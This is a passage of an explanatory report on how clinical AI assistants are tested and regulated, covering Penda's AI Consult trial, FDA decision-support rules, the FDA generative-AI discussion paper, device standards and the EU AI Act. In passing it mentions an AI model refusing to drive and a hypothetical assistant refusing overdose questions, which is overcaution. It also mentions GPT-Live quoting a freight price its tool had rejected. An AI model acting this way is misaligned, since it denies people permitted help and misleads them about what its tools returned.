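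The evidence on severe harm is much weaker. Reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events to the tool. With no attributed events among 4,693 patients, the formula for tests with no failures still allows a rate of up to about 1 in 1,560, or roughly 250 a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency stabilisation, for whom a mistake could be most dangerous. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) calls the tool safe, but the trial paper warns that the trial could not detect rare severe harms.

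Correct advice can also fail to reach the clinician. During the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but alerts did not always appear at that time, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after AI Consult's reviews, which were hidden from the clinician, had flagged the need for closer examination. These deaths suggest that the tool could save lives, and that a safety case has to cover the display as carefully as the model. The tool also depends on what the clinician types. In three of the study's 12 safety reports, it could not have helped because the necessary details were missing or the patient left early.

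Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. In the United States, whether it was regulated as a device would depend partly on whether clinicians can review the basis for the advice themselves. Regardless of its regulatory status, a safety case that relies on clinicians to catch bad advice should account for how often they fail to, which can be measured. For the old version, the failure rate was 58%. Penda could measure the rate for the current version without risk to patients by giving clinicians simulated cases at the pace of a normal clinic, including a few deliberately wrong alerts, and counting how many of those alerts they reject.

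## Medical device law and the EU AI Act

Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. In the United States, the same software could be a medical device for some patients and exempt for others. US law treats software as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, whether or not it contains a language model. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software unless an exemption applies.

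### Four conditions for exempt software

Congress created an exemption in 2016 for software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the law. The software must meet all four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
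3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that advises patients does not meet the third condition, so a telephone agent such as Polaris cannot use this exemption when it gives medical advice. However, the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk patient software.

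AI Consult comes closer to meeting the conditions because it reads typed notes and occasional vital signs, addresses a clinician, and gives a reason with each alert. The fourth condition is harder to meet. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and validated the software, including what data they used. A company that builds on a purchased model can name the guidelines in its prompt and publish its trial results, but it cannot describe training data that its supplier keeps secret. The FDA accepts other approaches if the clinician can still review the basis for the advice.

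The January 2026 version of the FDA's guidance relaxed the rule on software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software still fails the third condition, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. This is harder to judge with a language model, because the conclusion that there was only one sensible option may have come from the model itself.

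### How urgency changes the legal category

The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions under the third condition. The 2026 guidance moves this exclusion to the fourth, on the grounds that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns that many readers wrongly took the change to mean that urgent uses could now be exempt. The FDA's own examples show how a shorter time frame turns similar software into a regulated device:

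| The FDA does not enforce device rules | The FDA regulates it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay, to guide immediate action |

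The time that matters for device status is how long the clinician has to decide, not how fast the software responds. AI Consult's three-second reviews do not make it a device, and slowing them down would not exempt it. But the FDA lists software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a clinician. A red alert about an infant with low oxygen would probably count as a device function, while a warning that two medicines interact could stay exempt. One product can contain both functions.

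The FDA's reasoning is based on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. People may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the computer did not prompt them, and both errors are more likely under time pressure. It is therefore sensible to focus regulation on urgent software, but doing so also gives makers a reason to leave out urgent warnings, which could make a tool like AI Consult less useful to the sickest patients.

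The boundary is also vague. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not defined "time critical". The FDA refers to a "critical, time-sensitive task", which suggests that a busy clinic alone does not count. But a clinician who sees six patients an hour has ten minutes for each, and that haste may weaken the clinician's review just as much.

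### The discussion paper and its risk grid

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including language models. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas. It is still the best indication of what the agency might one day ask of a language assistant.

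The FDA's discussion paper rates each function of a device by how independently the software acts and how severe the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. Independence has four levels: information that does not direct anyone, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy rates low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department rates high, although the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection rates lower than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

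The three clinical assistants in the earlier sections might go here:

| Assistant and function | Independence | Severity of an error |
|---|---|---|
| AI Consult suggests a change to a treatment plan | Directs an action, but a clinician decides | Moderate to severe, depending on the illness |
| Polaris responds to a patient who reports an overdose | Directs an action, and the patient hears it first | Severe |
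| Hinata decides whether a patient needs a review after eye surgery | Close to autonomous for calls that nobody reviews | Severe, because a missed retinal detachment can cost the patient's sight |

These placements are illustrative. Hinata speaks from templates, so the paper would cover it only if a language model replaced them. Polaris also books appointments, which may not be a device function, so one product can fall in several places on the grid or none.

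A conversation's position on the grid can also change as it continues. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA's concern that an assistant may begin with general information and become more directive with each turn. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating of an output that in substance tells the patient what to do.

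Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid's axes with the older pair of probability and severity, since errors are more likely to reach the patient when there is less oversight. But independence is only a rough substitute for probability. Clinicians at least partly adopted 58% of the potentially harmful advice from the older version of AI Consult, so their supervision may reduce the risk much less than a place on the grid suggests.

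Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not explain which functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

### Exams for a device

A tester cannot try everything that patients might say to an assistant. The FDA therefore looks to how medicine assesses doctors, who pass exams and then work under supervision without being tested on every possible case. It calls this a competency-based approach. The assessment covers the finished product as customers will use it, not the language model alone.

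The exam is benchmarking, which means large-scale testing without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups:

| Group | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within the product's scope; admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculations such as doses and unit conversions; communication |
| Generalisability | Stable results across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations; equal performance across accents and patient groups |
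| Agents | Planning within safe limits; noticing tool errors; asking a person before an irreversible action |

Several of these match failures described in earlier sections. Aftab's insulin prototype mixed up pounds and kilograms, the models in MATRIX handled few emergencies correctly, and GPT-Live offered a freight price after its tool had rejected the amounts it tried. Response delay is not one of the ten elements. The emergency tests measure time to escalation, but this appears to mean how early in a developing case the assistant raises the alarm, so an assistant could do well despite long delays before it replies.

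The FDA would allow a language model to grade the answers if the grader is independent of both the device maker and the developer of the model being graded. In MATRIX, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded five assistants, one of which was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, so it would not meet this condition for that assistant.

After the exam comes clinical confirmation, for which the paper describes five methods. They expose patients to progressively more risk:

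- *Retrospective evaluation* runs the device on data from past patients.
- *Shadow deployment* runs it during real care but hides the output from staff. Penda did something similar when AI Consult invisibly reviewed the notes of clinicians without access to it.
- *Standardised patients* are trained actors, a more formal version of the nurses who posed as patients for Hippocratic AI.
- *Clinician adjudication* has clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
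- *A prospective study* follows patients while the device is in use, as Penda's 2026 trial did.

Not every device would need a prospective study. The FDA also asks how large the samples should be, which is difficult to settle. Under the formula for tests with no failures, a maker needs about 3,000 emergencies without a miss to support a claim that an assistant misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. If 1% of calls are emergencies, shadow deployment would have to cover about 300,000 calls. A benchmark can supply 3,000 emergencies quickly, but they are simulated, and real patients may describe theirs differently.

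For open-ended answers, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a clinical panel or with a median clinician. Such a consensus may be hard to reach. The physicians who rated Penda's notes often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

### Monitoring a model that somebody else can change

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for gradual decline in performance.

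Innolitics strongly favours the trade, which would benefit its clients. It argues that a study before launch tests only one version of a model in one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with it, because the agency has been reluctant to do so for other devices and some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

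Neither trials before release nor monitoring afterwards are good at finding rare errors. Suppose an assistant makes a dangerous error in 1 call out of 10,000. If each patient counts as one call, a trial with 4,693 patients, the number who used AI Consult in Penda's trial, has a 63% chance of including no such error. If the assistant then handles 1,000 calls a day and clinicians review a random 5%, they will see one dangerous error every 200 days on average, and about 20 will happen in that time. Monitoring eventually finds the problem, but patients bear the risk until it does.

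A change of model is a more sudden danger, and the device maker may not notice it. Innolitics has proposed running a fixed test every night to detect such changes. The test would reveal a large drop in quality at once, but it could miss a rise in rare errors. If the rate of dangerous errors rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 independent cases would still have a 37% chance of finding none on a given night. The nightly test therefore works best as a backup to a contract that keeps the model version fixed.

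The FDA suggests a voluntary master file for the model itself. The developer would confidentially submit details such as the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and known failures in healthcare, along with a commitment to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file without seeing it. MedTech Dive quotes a lawyer who compares this to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can disclose its ingredients to the FDA without revealing them to the drug company. As Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains, the file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to prove its own product safe. The FDA recognises that model developers have little incentive to take part.

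The paper includes separate questions about agents, which carry out several steps and use other software, but no separate rules for them. The FDA asks whether agents need extra testing because people have fewer chances to check the agents' work.

### Responses since 19 October

The comment period closed on 19 October. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

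The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but calls for objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers could place similar products differently. It warns that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories instead of the risk. It also objects to treating software for patients as riskier by default. The Chamber is right that a tool that prepares questions for a later appointment is less dangerous than one that changes tonight's dose. But a patient is usually less able than a clinician to notice when the same advice is wrong, which is the FDA's reason for considering a higher risk rating for patient software.

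Groups representing doctors and hospitals argue that developers should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This position is in tension with the exemption for decision-support software, which relies on the clinician to catch mistakes.

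The FDA does not appear to have issued draft guidance on generative AI since the comments closed. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

### Has the FDA authorised a language-model device?

Whether the FDA has authorised a language-model device depends on what counts as one. In September, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none enabled by generative AI. Yet the law firm McGuireWoods reports that the Californian company UpDoc says its diabetes assistant is the first cleared device with a patient-facing language model.

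The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 through the 510(k) route, which is for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice, chat or manual entry. A program then calculates the next dose from the clinician's settings. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

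The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* does not mention a language model. It describes a "Conversation Service" and requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic, so that the same data always lead to the same dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* interprets the design as a conversational interface around a fixed clinical protocol. Both documents could therefore be accurate, since the product may use a language model for conversation while the FDA cleared it as a dose calculator.

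As with the headlight interlock, the model cannot choose the dangerous action freely. But a misheard reading, such as "one fifteen" heard as 150, would still cause a wrong dose, just as a wrong unit did in Aftab's insulin prototype. The decision summary marks clinical studies as "not applicable" and gives no error rate for spoken readings.

The FDA also approved a plan for future changes, which lets UpDoc add languages and new ways to enter data without another application if the updated software passes every test. Even if the software made no errors on 300 independent spoken readings, its true error rate could be as high as 1%. The six kinds of change in the plan do not include replacing the language model, so UpDoc would have to assess separately whether a new model needed fresh clearance.

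Other products are further from being cleared language assistants. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes cleared software that was developed from a large general model, but that software finds abnormalities in images. Limbic's voice agent, which provides therapy by telephone, is in an FDA pilot that lets companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation.

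### ISO 14971 and IEC 62304

Device makers in both the US and the EU commonly follow two international standards when preparing each application. One of them, ISO 14971, covers risk management. The maker lists hazards, estimates the probability and severity of harm, reduces the risks and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. To reduce risks, the maker first looks for a safer design, then adds protective measures such as alarms, and uses warnings to users last. After launch, the maker has to collect information from real use and revise the analysis. England's NHS standards require much the same analysis in a hazard log.

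IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical device software. It divides software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause: A for none, B for non-serious injury and C for serious injury or death. Higher classes require more detailed design and testing. The maker writes down requirements, tests the software against them, controls versions and investigates problems. For each component it did not develop under the standard ("software of unknown provenance"), the maker has to state what the component must do and identify the exact version.

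A cloud model strains these rules in several ways:

- *The version may be unclear.* If a supplier changes the model behind an unchanged name, the maker's records describe a system that no longer exists.
- *Old risk estimates may not apply.* A probability of harm estimated from calls with the old model may be wrong for the new one.
- *An update can add a new hazard.* A medical assistant that begins to refuse questions about overdoses, much as GPT-6 Astra sometimes refused to drive, would need a new entry in the risk analysis.
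- *Requirements are hard to write.* Lenz notes that pass marks should come from the design requirements, but that the FDA's paper does not explain how to write these for a device with variable outputs.

Keeping the version fixed solves the first three problems until the supplier withdraws that version. UpDoc separates conversation from dosing, which helps with the fourth problem because the maker can write an exact requirement for the dosing calculation.

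### The EU AI Act: devices and cars

EU law has no equivalent exemption for software whose advice a clinician can review. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment is a medical device of class IIa or higher, and an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, an AI product that needs such an assessment is automatically "high-risk", so the Act's detailed duties apply directly, on top of device law.

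Cars also need outside approval, but the Act puts them in a separate group to which its detailed duties do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead take those duties into account when it writes future technical rules under vehicle law.

Oddly, this means the Act imposes fewer duties on more dangerous voice assistants in cars, at least until the vehicle rules are updated. An assistant that only chats and gives directions is usually not high-risk, so the main duty is to tell people they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. An assistant that can switch off the headlights is arguably a safety component, because its failure endangers people, which would make it high-risk. But the Act's wording then places it in the vehicle group, where even the disclosure duty no longer applies directly.

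The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards that support them were late. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates, which apply as follows:

| Product | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Software that sorts emergency calls or triages emergency patients, a use that the Act lists as high-risk | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
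| Medical device with AI that needs a notified body | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety-related AI in a car | No direct duties | No direct duties |

A triage assistant may belong in both of the first two rows, so its maker would be wise to plan for the earlier date. A product on sale before the date that applies to it comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Switching to a new language model could count as such a change.

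The postponement does not cover the companies that train general-purpose models. Since August 2025, the Act has required them to document their models' capabilities and limitations for firms that build on those models. This duty covers some of the information that the FDA hopes to receive voluntarily, but it does not require a supplier to keep an old version available.

### Accuracy, oversight and response time

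The AI Act requires high-risk products to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. The maker must state the accuracy in the instructions and design the product to cope with errors and faults, for example with a backup. The Act sets no numerical minimum and does not require identical answers to identical questions. A model whose answers vary could therefore comply if its maker can show that the variation stays within acceptable limits.

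The oversight rules require that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard an output, and intervene or stop the system. A tick-box that a clinician clicks without reading would be poor evidence that they can do these things.

The AI Act, the two standards and the FDA's guidance set no maximum response time for a language assistant. Under IEC 62304, the maker writes its own timing requirements and tests against them. UpDoc's change plan requires updates to preserve the system's response times, but the FDA's summary does not give those times in seconds.

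Makers can derive a deadline from the duty of oversight, because a person can only overrule advice that arrives before the decision takes effect. Penda's first automatic reviews often came too late. The maker of such a tool could require the review to appear before the clinician normally explains the treatment to the patient, and measure how often it does.
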